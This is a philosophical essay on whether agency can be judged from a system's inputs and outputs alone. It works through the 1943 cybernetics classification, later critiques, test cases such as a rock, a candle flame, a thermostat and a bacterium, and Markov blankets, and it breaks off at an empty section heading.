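# Telling agents from non-agents by their inputs and outputs

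## What it means to judge agency by inputs and outputs

An agent is, roughly, something that steers outcomes towards a goal. Biologists, philosophers, engineers and computer scientists disagree about how simple an agent can be. One way to settle a disputed case is to examine the thing's internal workings and look for whatever does the steering. Another is to study only its inputs and outputs.

It is hard to say what in an object's inputs and outputs makes it an agent. A rock warms in the sun, a candle flame leans over in a draught, a thermostat switches a heater on when the room cools, and a bacterium swims towards sugar. Each affects its surroundings and is affected by them, yet most people would call at most two of them agents, and many would count only the bacterium.

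The rough definition above follows *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), which finds it across biology, philosophy and the study of complex systems. The paper breaks it into four conditions, largely borrowed from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adjusts its actions in light of them. No instrument measures goals directly, so we can judge agency from outside only if having a goal leaves some trace in the inputs and outputs that a rock could not also leave.

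### The basic terms

A *system* is a part of the world with a boundary around it. Its *inputs* are the variables through which its surroundings affect it, and its *outputs* are the variables through which it affects them. For the thermostat, the obvious choices are the room temperature as input and the state of the heater switch as output. Somebody has to choose these variables, and the choice can affect whether the system is judged to be an agent.

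*Behaviour* in everyday speech means what a thing has done. Here it means something larger: the full relation between a system's input histories and its outputs, including inputs that nobody has ever given it. If x₁, x₂, …, xₜ are the inputs up to time t and yₜ is the output at that time, the behaviour of a deterministic system is a function f with

yₜ = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ).

If the system is partly random, f takes the past inputs and outputs and gives a probability for each possible next output. It takes the whole history because the latest input alone is often not enough. For example, a thermostat might turn the heater on below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and change nothing in between. At 20 degrees, the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room crossed last.

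The rule f is called a *device* when an engineer describes the thermostat without mentioning a goal, and a *policy* when someone is considering the thermostat as a possible agent. "Policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning and deciding over time to achieve a goal. A *behavioural criterion* is a test for agency that depends only on f, so two systems with the same f must get the same verdict, whatever is inside them.

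### Records, experiments and inspection

No observer ever sees all of f. Suppose that during a warm week in July the room never falls below 22 degrees and the heater stays off. A log of that week is a passive record, and it fits a working thermostat, a thermostat with a cut wire and an empty plastic box equally well. Holding a bag of ice against the sensor would identify the working thermostat in about a minute. This is an experiment on the inputs, because the observer sets the temperature instead of waiting for the weather to change it. Unscrewing the cover is inspection of the inside, and it would also distinguish the cut wire from the empty box. A behavioural criterion may use passive records and experiments on the inputs, but not inspection of the inside.

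The gap between record and behaviour matters most when a system has not reached its goal. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Tugby (2024) points out in *The property of goal-directedness* that the crouching is equally consistent with the cat being after a mouse or a bird. The natural way to resolve this is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. That is a question about f, and an experimenter could answer it by releasing a mouse.

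Experiments can mislead too. Scheffler observed that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream, so a trial with cream would wrongly suggest that it had been crouching to get cream. Tugby describes the opposite error. The owner holds out some salmon just as the mouse appears, and the cat abandons the hunt, so the trial wrongly suggests that it was not after a mouse.

In our terms, cream and salmon are further inputs, and f already includes the cat's response to each of them, alone or together. It is hard to get from that complete list of responses to the one goal behind the crouching. Tugby doubts that anyone will do so without circularity, though he does not claim to have proved it impossible. He explores the idea that being directed at a goal is a real property of the cat that explains its responses, rather than shorthand for them. If he is right, a behavioural criterion could still give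 good evidence of agency but could not define it.

### The classification of 1943

The modern version of the project began with a seven-page essay by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Norbert Wiener's war work with Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to calculate from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, a field that studied complex systems and flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s.

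Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined an object's output as any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input as any outside event that modifies it. A "behavioristic" study examines the output and its relation to the input, and leaves out the object's structure. They contrasted this with "functional" study, which examines inner organisation (nearly the reverse of what many philosophers now mean by "functional"). They defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. They admitted that this definition was too broad to be useful without subdivision, and most of the essay divides behaviour into narrower classes.

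They first divide behaviour into active and passive. Behaviour is active if the object is the source of the energy in its output, and passive if all that energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone. A bird's soaring flight also counts as passive, because the bird only controls energy that stays outside it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event. By this definition, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism behaves purposefully. A roulette wheel does not, because its makers designed it to have no purpose. Neither does a clock, which is orderly but moves towards no final condition, nor a gun, because the goal belongs to whoever fires it. They conceded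 that the definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", and used physiology to defend the concept of purpose instead. They argued that a person who decides to drink selects a purpose and the muscles follow, whereas an experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex sets off the movement without the purpose.

The essay further divides purposeful behaviour into behaviour with feedback and behaviour without it. Engineers say there is feedback whenever some of the output returns as input, even when it adds to the signal, as in some amplifiers. The essay means only negative feedback, in which the object's distance from its goal controls what it does next, and signals from the goal hold back outputs that would overshoot. A snake striking at a frog is purposeful without feedback, because no signal from the frog alters the strike once it begins. Feedback helps when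 the goal moves, but it can also make errors grow. A machine that chases a light can overshoot, get a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

Finally, feedback behaviour may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it without predicting where the source will go. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Shooting with a bow requires prediction of an even higher order.

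These arguments don't quite follow the rule about leaving out structure. The argument about the snake relies on the speed of nerve impulses, and the argument about the motor cortex also relies on internal evidence. An experimenter could test the claim about the snake without such evidence by moving the frog mid-strike and watching whether the snake corrects. It is less clear what experiment on inputs would establish the purpose.

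The essay does not discuss the rock, the flame, the thermostat or the bacterium, but its definitions can be applied to them:

| Case | Input | Output | Place in the 1943 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Sunlight | Warmth | Passive by day, arguably active after sunset |
| Candle flame | Draught | Leaning, heat, light | Active; purposeful only on a generous reading |
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Heater on or off | Active if its power supply is part of it; purposeful, with feedback, not predictive |
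| Swimming bacterium | Sugar concentration | Movement | Active, purposeful, with feedback, not predictive |

The thermostat and the bacterium fall in the same class. This fits the aim of Rosenblueth and colleagues, who wanted a single analysis for machines and organisms. The energy test works less well. An object counts as active even if it stored its energy from an earlier input, so a rock that gives off the day's heat at night seems to qualify. A thermostat on mains current only controls energy from outside, as a soaring bird does, so it counts as passive unless we include the power supply as part of it.

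### Taylor's objection and the reply

Seven years later, the philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the essay's definitions as far too broad. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a static object exhibits behaviour as soon as other things move around it. He also pointed out that the essay defines a goal in terms of "correlation" but never explains the word. He assumed that Rosenblueth and colleagues meant it only in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated when they stand in some mutual relationship.

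On that reading, ordinary objects easily meet the definition. A stone that rolls down a hill and stops against a fence has reached a final condition and a definite spatial relation to another object, just as a torpedo has when it reaches a ship. The definition provides no way to distinguish the ship, as the torpedo's goal, from the fence, where the stone only happened to stop. Taylor suspected that nobody could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

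Philosophy of Science published Richard Taylor's paper, a reply and his rejoinder in its October 1950 issue. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote that there seemed to be "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". They defended their position and tried to sharpen it. According to Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, they held that whether a machine is purposeful does not depend on its designer's purposes. In their examples, the goal of a sound-homing torpedo is the source of the sound, the goal of a light-seeking machine is the light, and the goal of a mechanical dog that chases a rabbit is the rabbit. Tugby reports another of their examples, a weapon that turns out to be organised to kill innocent people, against its designer's intentions.

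This defence relies mainly on negative feedback. Rózsahegyi illustrates the point with a wall clock that stops at eleven. The final position of the hands does not explain how the clock ran beforehand, whereas one cannot explain the torpedo's turns without mentioning the ship. The same answer applies to the stone, because no signal from the fence guided it down the hill.

The requirement of negative feedback does not so clearly exclude a flame. Taylor paraphrased negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. A flame bent by a draught straightens when the draught drops, because hot gas rises, and one can loosely call the upright position its goal and the lean its error. To exclude the flame, Rosenblueth and Wiener would need to explain what makes something a signal and not merely a force.

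Scheffler found a further problem, which Rózsahegyi takes up. If the goal is a final condition, it lies in the future and cannot be sending signals now. So the goal must be the object that sends them, such as the light or the rabbit. But Rosenblueth and Wiener also allowed machines that avoid light, and a light-avoider takes its signals from the same lamp as a light-seeker. The two machines differ in the relation to the lamp that each tends to bring about. Rózsahegyi concluded that this relation is the goal, and that nobody can explain why a machine tends toward it without mentioning the people who built the machine. That may be true of the machine's history, but it does not show that one needs to know the history to tell, by moving the lamp, whether the machine seeks or avoids light.

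Taylor's own alternative, which he supplied after Rosenblueth and Wiener rebuked him for offering none, rested on belief and desire.

### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also used belief and desire, but as part of a way of describing a system. As Abel and colleagues summarise him, an observer can take different stances towards the same object. An observer who takes the physical stance works with the object's physical properties, which is enough for a stone rolling down a hill. One who takes the design stance predicts what the object will do from how it is designed, as most people do with a thermostat. One who takes the intentional stance works with beliefs and desires. This stance helps with a chess program, because an opponent can hardly trace the currents in the chip but can often guess the next move by supposing that the program wants to win and knows the rules. An observer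 could also take the intentional stance towards the stone and credit it with a wish to reach the bottom. Dennett's test is whether the description is useful, and for the stone it adds nothing to the physics. The thermostat is harder to classify, and Abel and colleagues use the two examples to ask which principles could decide such cases. They suggest that one might define "useful" more precisely as predictive or explanatory power.

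### Why anyone would want a behavioural criterion

The most obvious advantage of judging agency by inputs and outputs is practical. An observer often cannot open the system, would destroy it by doing so, or would not know what to look for inside. Anyone with access to the inputs and outputs can study them, and two people who disagree about whether the system is an agent can repeat the experiment.

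A behavioural criterion also ignores what a system is made of. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids and conduct electricity mainly by ions, while machines are mostly metal and conduct by electrons. The eye takes in a scene with about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel, whereas the television receiver of their day did a comparable job with the equivalent of one cone, scanning about 20 million times a second. A criterion written in terms of neurons or membranes would exclude machines whatever they did. Rosenblueth and colleagues knew of no quality unique to either organisms or machines, but said that whether the two should always be studied alike might depend on finding one.

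Judging agency by inputs and outputs also means disregarding how a system came to exist. Tugby observes that if a machine's goal had to come from its designer's intentions, we would only be explaining one kind of purpose by another. A thermostat that came together by accident would keep a room at 20 degrees just as well as one from a factory, so a behavioural criterion has to treat them alike.

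## What a common-sense test of a criterion should require

The 1943 definition of purpose needs repair because it counts Taylor's stone as purposeful, and nobody thinks that a stone aims at a fence. We can test any behavioural criterion in the same way, by applying it to things whose status is hardly in doubt. We should choose those things, and the rules for applying the criterion to them, in advance. Otherwise someone who likes the criterion can drop an awkward case, or redraw its boundary, after seeing the result.

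### Intuitions as evidence

This procedure treats intuitions about agency as evidence. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has suggested that intuitions play a role in philosophy like that of experimental data in science, so a theory should mostly agree with them in simple and obvious cases. Many philosophers already work this way. *Intuitions Aren't Shared That Way* quotes Alexander, who describes intuitions as data that philosophical theories have to explain and compares their role to that of perception. A theory may still reject an intuition, as a physicist may throw out a bad reading, but only if most other intuitions solidly support the theory.

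A single counterexample can seriously weaken a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several for definitions of life. Geological formations are organised, as living things are, and fire also processes energy. The encyclopedia concludes that the world is too complex for a few criteria to decide every marginal case. That is a good reason to require only that a criterion for agency get the clear cases right.

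One possible clear case of a non-agent is a black hole. A reader commenting on *Decomposing Agency*, an online essay, suggested, as a rule of thumb, asking whether a proposed definition would class a black hole as an agent. Black holes tend to pass definitions that equate agency with optimisation or with compression. The comment was a response to another reader's definition, which excluded a cubic metre of rock because it has no interior, in the sense that whatever information reaches the surface passes straight through to the inside. It was unclear whether this reason also excluded a black hole. The other reader then speculated that a black hole might be an agent whose actions are all internal. That keeps the definition but gives up the intuition that a black hole is not an agent. It also doesn't help an observer who has access only to outputs, because internal actions would never appear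 in them.

### Five properties from the literature

Much of the recent writing on goal-directedness is about AI, and five properties recur in it.

A criterion for agency should restrict what counts as a goal. One common way to represent a goal is a utility function, which gives each possible course of events a number for how desirable it is. If every utility function counted as a goal, every system would perfectly achieve some goal, because one such function assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. So the criterion should admit only some utility functions, perhaps the simple ones, or describe goals in some other way.

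Attributing goals to a system should also help an observer explain and predict its behavior, and should help more when the system is more goal-directed. For example, someone watching AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may be unable to predict its next move but still be fairly sure that it will win.

A goal-directed system should generalise, meaning it should keep pursuing its goal when its circumstances change. Psychologists have contrasted goal-directed behaviour with habit for more than fifty years. Habits are quicker and take less effort than deliberate pursuit of a goal, but they are more rigid.

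Far-sightedness, or concern for the long-term consequences of one's actions, is a requirement almost only in writing on AI safety, where the worry is about systems that plan far ahead. Neuroscientists and Dennett do not require it.

The last property is efficiency. The more goal-directed a system is, the more directly it should move towards whatever it can achieve. How much it can eventually achieve matters little beyond a minimum, since a weak chess player may want to win as much as a grandmaster does.

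This list collects intuitions from the literature without endorsing them. Anyone who proposes a definition should discuss all five but may have good reason to reject some. Far-sightedness is the easiest to give up, because requiring it would count against a bacterium that responds only to the last few moments. Explainability and generalisation are more plausible, but each is the basis of a particular family of criteria, so requiring either would settle the choice between families in advance.

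Another difference is that the five properties describe agents, while an acceptance test has to assess a *criterion*. A criterion could respect all five properties and still be useless because nobody could run it, or because its result changed when somebody switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

### The four cases

The rock is the simplest. Take sunlight and air temperature as its inputs and its own warmth as its output. To a good approximation its temperature T obeys

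C dT/dt = P − h(T − Tₐ),

where P is the power it absorbs from the sun, Tₐ is the air temperature, C is the heat needed to warm the rock by one degree, and h measures how readily it loses heat to the air. In steady conditions the rock settles at Tₐ + P/h. If someone heats it with a blowtorch, it drifts back to the same value. Even a rock, then, returns to a fixed condition after a disturbance, and a criterion that asks for nothing more will admit it.

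*Normativity* (Allen and Bickhard, 2011) distinguishes things that are stable at equilibrium, such as rocks and atoms, from things that last only while energy flows through them. A rock sealed off from its surroundings could last for cosmological lengths of time, while a candle flame would go out.

The flame's inputs are draughts, oxygen and wax, and its outputs are heat, light and the direction in which it leans. (Whether the wick and the wax are inputs or parts of the system depends on where one draws the boundary.) Allen and Bickhard describe several ways in which the flame keeps itself burning. Its heat melts wax, which seeps up the wick, turns to vapour and burns, keeping the temperature high enough for burning to continue. The hot gas rises, carrying away waste and drawing in fresh oxygen. The flame can recover from a light draught but goes out in a strong one.

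As before, the thermostat's input is the room temperature and its output is the heater switch. In an old-fashioned model, a strip of two metals bends as it warms, because one expands more than the other, and this opens a contact and turns the heater off. When the room cools, the strip straightens and turns the heater on again, which completes the feedback loop. Unlike the flame, the thermostat does nothing to keep itself in existence. The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist notes that a machine returns to equilibrium when someone switches it off and can stay there indefinitely. A thermostat left in a drawer for ten years may well work when someone wires it in again.

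For the bacterium, the input is the concentration of sugar around it and the output is its movement. It can only run, which means swimming roughly straight ahead, or tumble, which leaves it pointing in a random direction. According to Antikythera's *Survival*, it cannot tell left from right or up from down. Howard Berg and his colleagues showed in the 1970s that it still reaches food by tumbling more often when the concentration falls and less often when it rises.

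A simplified version in one dimension shows why this works. Suppose each tumble leaves the bacterium equally likely to face up or down the gradient, it swims at speed v, and its runs last τ₊ on average when it is heading up and τ₋ when it is heading down. If tumbles take no time, it drifts upwards at an average speed of

v(τ₊ − τ₋)/(τ₊ + τ₋).

If a bacterium's upward runs last 1.2 seconds and its downward runs last 1 second, it moves up the sugar gradient at about 9 per cent of its swimming speed. To do this, it must compare the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago, but it doesn't need to know where the sugar is. Its output therefore depends on its input history, and because the tumbling is partly random, f gives probabilities.

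Allen and Bickhard say that the flame is limited because it can do only one thing, which is burn, whereas the bacterium can switch between activities to suit the conditions. They do not discuss thermostats, but their two distinctions sort all four cases:

| Case | Helps to keep itself going | Switches activity to suit conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes |
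| Swimming bacterium | Yes | Yes |

A rock alone is too easy a test because almost any extra condition excludes it. It releases only energy it has stored, does nothing to preserve itself, and has no alternatives. A flame is a harder test because it is active, responds to its surroundings, recovers from small disturbances, and can die. People often cite these same features to explain why living things are agents. Allen and Bickhard go further and hold that a flame has a stake in its own existence, so what it does can be good or bad for it, but they say that such a system is not necessarily an agent.

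Their reason for excluding the flame, that it does "only one thing", is harder to state in terms of inputs and outputs. A flame burns brighter with more oxygen and leans further in a stronger draught, so that "one thing" covers a wide range of outputs. One could equally describe the bacterium as doing one thing, turning its flagella, in ways that vary with the sugar. The distinction may be sound as physics, but a behavioural criterion needs its own way to draw it from inputs and outputs.

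### The requirements

The requirements on a criterion, with the error that each one catches, are as follows.

| Requirement | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Clear cases come out right | A definition that is far too broad or far too narrow |
| The clear non-agents include active, responsive and self-maintaining things | Mistaking liveliness for agency |
| One rule fixes the boundary, inputs and outputs in every case | Choosing the variables to suit the verdict |
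| The criterion could have failed | Finding a goal in anything at all |
| Harmless recoding leaves the verdict alone | Reading agency into the notation |
| Borderline cases may get a degree | Forcing a yes or no where there is none |
| A sleeping or obstructed agent still counts | Mistaking present activity for agency |
| A finite amount of data is enough | A definition that nobody can apply |

In the clear cases, a criterion should place the bacterium well above the rock and the flame. It may count the thermostat as an agent or not. The set should include a positive case because a criterion that rejects everything would classify the rock and the flame correctly. Barandiaran and Egbert (2014), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, give one reason for choosing the bacterium. We can describe a bacterium as failing to move up a sugar gradient, but it makes little or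 no sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit.

Like the flame, autocatalysis and hurricanes are useful non-agents on which to test a criterion. In autocatalysis, the product of a chemical reaction speeds up the reaction that makes it. The philosopher Miguel García-Valdecasas argues that such processes aren't directed at any end, even though they have the defining features of autopoiesis, a theory that characterises organisms as systems that produce themselves. Heat from the sea sustains a hurricane. Anyone who thinks self-maintenance makes a bacterium an agent has to explain why these processes aren't agents too, or accept that they are.

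The rule about boundaries prevents observers from getting the verdicts they want by treating systems differently. Suppose an observer tests a bacterium by varying the sugar for an hour, and tests a rock by kicking it once. The bacterium's responses will look far richer, partly because it had more chances to respond. Under the 1943 scheme, the thermostat was active or passive depending on whether its power supply lay inside the boundary. An observer who draws the boundary separately for each system can get almost any pattern of verdicts. The rule itself may be open to dispute, but an observer who applies it to the bacterium must also apply it to the flame.

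A test of a criterion should require that it reject some possible behaviour. One simple check is to apply the criterion to a record of coin tosses. If the coin counts as pursuing a goal, then applying the criterion to a bacterium is uninformative too.

A criterion's verdict on a thermostat should not depend on whether the log gives temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, or on whether "on" is recorded as 1 or 0. But not every reversible recoding is harmless. Suppose a broken thermostat's output yₜ is always 0, and let g be the rule of a working one, with outputs 0 and 1. We can define a new output zₜ that equals yₜ when g gives 0 and the opposite of yₜ when g gives 1. Anyone who knows the inputs can recover yₜ from zₜ, yet zₜ is exactly what a working thermostat would put out, because the recoding itself applies g. Harmless recodings should therefore include only fixed changes of label or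 unit, applied to each variable separately and in the same way at all times. For a quantity such as temperature, they should also keep nearby values near each other, because otherwise "close to 20 degrees" would lose its meaning.

A criterion can give different verdicts at different levels of description without breaking the rule about recoding, because ignoring a system's parts discards information instead of relabelling it. In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings in a way that informs its later interactions. On their account, an atom can be an agent if we regard it as made of particles, but not if we regard it as a single thing without parts. They accept this and call their account perspectival. Anyone applying such a criterion has to choose the level of description before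 reaching a verdict, and use the same policy for the rock.

Barzegar and colleagues also make agency a matter of degree. Above a threshold, a system with a more complex model is a more complex agent. Degrees seem right for a thermostat, but they can also hide a criterion's failures. If a criterion gives a rock 0.4 and a bacterium 0.5, saying that agency comes in degrees doesn't justify those scores.

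Their account handles inactivity less well. They exclude any system that does not interact with its surroundings, however complex it is. Read strictly, this means that a bacterium would stop being an agent when frozen and become one again when thawed. A behavioural criterion can avoid this if temperature is among the inputs, because f then includes the frozen bacterium's response to warming. An observer who recorded only sugar as an input could not tell a frozen bacterium from a grain of sand.

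The test should also include agents that are obstructed or incompetent. A cat on a short lead pulls toward a mouse it cannot reach, and a criterion based only on whether it reaches the mouse will fail to identify it as an agent. A bad chess player makes poor moves but pursues the same goal as a good one.

Finally, the criterion should be possible to apply. No finite record settles f with certainty, since a device might behave like a thermostat for a million readings and then behave differently. But given stated assumptions about what kinds of system are possible, a practical amount of data should make the chance of a wrong verdict small. A criterion that depends on the length of the shortest computer program for f doesn't meet this standard as it stands, because no general procedure can find that length.

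This is in tension with the requirement to count sleeping agents as agents. The longer an agent may lie dormant, and the more unusual the input that might wake it, the more experiments we need before we can call anything a non-agent. No criterion can avoid this altogether, so we can only state how long we wait and which inputs we try, and accept that we will miss an agent that stays dormant throughout.

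### When intuitions conflict

One might object that intuitions about agency disagree too much to serve as data. Definitions of agency do disagree widely. In Edge's *The Adjacent Possible*, the biologist Stuart Kauffman requires an autonomous agent to reproduce itself and to do at least one thermodynamic work cycle, which includes nearly all free-living cells and excludes every thermostat. Dennett is willing to treat a thermostat as having beliefs and desires. Barzegar and colleagues describe still wider extremes. They read Carlo Rovelli's account as making every interacting system an agent, while Giulio Tononi and his collaborators require some minimal degree of consciousness. Barzegar and colleagues place their own view between these two, and it allows that four electrons might qualify.

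Some of this disagreement is less serious than it looks, because it is between theories, and a person can hold a theory that counts the rock as an agent while finding that result uncomfortable. David Lewis says that intuitions are simply opinions, some more firmly held than others (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intuitions). If so, we should give the firm ones more weight. Opinion about the rock is very firm, and opinion about the flame is somewhat less so. Opinion about the thermostat is so divided that it should have almost no weight, so a criterion may classify the thermostat either way.

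Some conflicts may also arise because people are talking about different things. *We are confused about agency* rejects the claim in its title, with about 65 per cent confidence. It points to the many powerful concepts shared across an extensive literature in statistics, economics, game theory and other fields, and suggests that agency may be intricate and many-sided instead of confusing. Kauffman could then be right about what it takes to be a self-sustaining organism, and Dennett about when talk of goals helps with prediction.

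But part of the objection remains. Someone might sincerely believe that a flame is an agent, or that a bacterium is not. The first belief is not absurd, because hurricanes and other non-living systems show many behaviours that we associate with life. Such a person will think the acceptance test uses the wrong clear cases, and no argument about recoding or finite data will change their mind. They can still replace the flame with a planet, or the bacterium with a cat, and run the rest of the test unchanged.

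### Whether the line depends on its purpose

A more radical objection is that there is no right line between agents and non-agents, only lines that suit different purposes. SJ Beard argues in *Agency is not a natural kind* that agency is a lens we built to make sense of messy systems and does not mark a clear boundary in the world. Beard compares this to Derek Parfit's view that questions about whether someone is the same person are really questions about other facts, such as psychological connections. "Agent" would then be a useful summary of facts about how a system makes decisions, though less reliable for other systems than for humans.

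Two readers of the essay raised doubts. One pointed out that agency is as natural as many other concepts in biology if a natural kind is just a concept that is useful in science, a view associated with W. V. Quine. The other argued that evolution makes agency a rather natural concept, especially for organisms that can move, sense and manipulate things. Beard agreed that evolution is likely to produce goal-directedness, but expected it to remain imperfect.

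If Beard is right, the purpose affects which cases are clear and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Beard gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. Nobody thought the uranium wanted anything, but imagining that it did made people more careful, and in that setting wrongly treating something as an agent did very little harm. The same mistake would ruin a biologist's count of the agents in a pond.

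Whatever its purpose, a criterion should exclude some systems, and its verdict should not depend on the choice of units. A safety officer and a biologist may draw the line between agents and non-agents in different places, but both need to choose their variables by a single rule and reach a verdict from the data they can get.

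## Drawing the boundary and choosing the inputs and outputs

An observer must decide where a system ends and which variables to measure at its edge before recording its inputs and outputs. Those choices can determine whether the system counts as an agent, even for something as simple as a rock.

### What are the inputs of a rock?

One answer is forces. People push rocks and kick them, and the output is then the rock's motion. Suppose someone pushes a 2 kg rock across very slippery ice with a force of 4 newtons for one second. The rock speeds up to 2 metres per second and, if we ignore friction, keeps that speed. In general its velocity is

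v(t) = v(0) + J(t)/m,

where m is its mass and J(t) adds up every push so far, each multiplied by how long it lasted. The rock never returns to its old speed unless something pushes it back.

We could instead choose heat, as we did earlier. The effect of a disturbance then fades. If someone heats the rock to 10 degrees above its steady temperature, the excess after time t is 10e^(−ht/C) degrees, where C is the rock's heat capacity and h is its rate of heat loss. If C/h is one hour, about 3.7 degrees remain after one hour and 0.5 after three.

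A crude criterion might count a system as an agent if its output returns to a fixed value after a disturbance. The rock passes if we record heat and fails if we record forces. A better criterion might be just as sensitive to the choice of variables.

We also have to decide which variables are the inputs. Newton's law relates force to motion without marking either as the cause. An experimenter who applies a set force to the rock and measures its motion treats force as the input. If a machine instead moves the rock along a set path and the experimenter measures the force required, motion is the input. The output then depends only on the rock's current acceleration, so earlier pushes no longer affect it.

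Moving the boundary can hide the behavior that makes a system look like an agent. If we draw it around the thermostat, the input is the room temperature, and we can see that the thermostat keeps it near 20 degrees. If we draw it around the heated room, the input is the outdoor temperature and the output is the power the heater draws. In cold weather this power averages about k(20 − T), where T is the outdoor temperature and k is the heat the room loses per degree of difference. The room temperature is now inside the system, so the observer has no record of it. The observer might guess that 20 degrees is special, because the heater stops drawing power when it is that warm outside, but would not see the system hold anything steady.

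Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick seems to be part of the observer when they feel their way through a dark room with it and sense the wall at its tip, but part of the surroundings when they are only carrying it. Abel and colleagues also cite Nan Jiang, who considered a learning program that processes its observations through a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units. The boundary could enclose every layer and the program's random number generator, or only the last few layers. Jiang showed that this choice can even change which policy is optimal.

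The molecular noise behind the bacterium's tumbling is like the random number generator. If the noise is inside the boundary, f gives only the probability of each output. If we count the noise as another input, f becomes deterministic, and the bacterium responds to noise as reliably as it does to sugar.

### The Markov blanket

Some researchers hope to find the boundary in the data instead of choosing it. Their usual tool is the *Markov blanket*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning about uncertain events.

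Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) use a burglar alarm to explain Markov blankets in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*. A burglar or a cat moving in the house can set off the alarm, and so can a power surge. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear the alarm. John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent.

Suppose the alarm sounds on one evening in ten. Gloria phones on most of those evenings and never on any other, while John phones with probability 0.8 if the alarm sounds and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the owner knows nothing else about the evening, the probability that John phones is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. If Gloria phones, the alarm must have sounded, so the probability that John will phone rises to 0.8. But if the owner knows that the alarm has sounded, the probability is 0.8 whether or not Gloria phones. The two calls are statistically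 dependent, but they become independent once we know whether the alarm sounded.

The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once their values are known, makes it independent of all the rest. For John's call, it consists of the alarm and his tinnitus. For movement in the house, it consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because, once the alarm has sounded, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely.

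We can apply the same idea to a system and its surroundings. If i stands for the variables inside, e for those outside and b for the blanket, then

p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) p(e | b).

The neuroscientist Karl Friston divides the blanket into sensory states and active states, which correspond to inputs and outputs. For the thermostat, these would be the temperature at the sensor and the state of the heater switch.

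This equation is too strict for a system with a memory. A bacterium carries a trace of how much sugar there was a moment ago, and that trace is correlated with where the bacterium has been. Someone who knew its present inputs and outputs could still learn something about its inside by looking at its surroundings. It is more reasonable to require only that the outside has no direct effect on what the inside does next:

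p(iₜ₊₁ | iₜ, bₜ, eₜ) = p(iₜ₊₁ | iₜ, bₜ).

If some influence gets past the recorded inputs, the system may respond differently to the same input history. For example, a magnet near a thermostat's contacts could hold them shut at any temperature. An experimenter can look for such influences by repeating the same inputs while changing other things nearby. We choose the boundary, but these experiments can show that we chose it badly.

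### Flames and membranes

Friston holds that a cell has a Markov blanket, its membrane, and that a candle flame cannot have one because its particles are in constant flux. If he is right, Markov blankets would separate the bacterium from the flame, the hardest of our non-agents to exclude.

But cells constantly rebuild their membranes too, taking in pieces and adding new ones as they grow, repair themselves and move material in and out. Biologists estimate that the slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its whole membrane in about 4 to 10 minutes. Cells also replace their enzymes long before they die. If a blanket had to consist of particular particles, a cell would lose its blanket many times while still alive.

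Friston's defenders could say that the blanket consists of variables, such as the sugar concentration at the cell's surface, rather than particular molecules. On this definition the cell still has a blanket, but so does the flame. The flame's blanket consists of the temperature, gases, air flow and light at every point on a surface just outside it, because the air further away can affect the flame only by first changing something on that surface. A cubic metre of empty air has a blanket for the same reason, since physical influences generally pass from each place to the next. Blankets defined this way are everywhere and overlap, so having one doesn't show that something is an agent.

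It can also be hard to keep track of a system over time. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, discusses gliders, which are small patterns that travel across a grid of cells as each cell follows the same simple rule. Many methods pick out patterns at each moment separately and then have to match them up. When two gliders collide, these methods may not determine whether a glider that emerges is one of the original two. Biehl finds the same problem in Friston's use of blankets. The problem matters here because f takes a system's whole input history. If two candle flames merge, we have to decide which earlier inputs belong to the merged flame's history.

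Biehl proposes looking for patterns that extend across both space and time, and counting a pattern as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. For example, half a living organism is much rarer than a whole one, so the presence of one half makes the other more probable. Soap bubbles also meet this condition, and Biehl accepts that not every entity is an agent. Testing for the condition is infeasible in large systems without major approximations.

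### Who supplies the blanket

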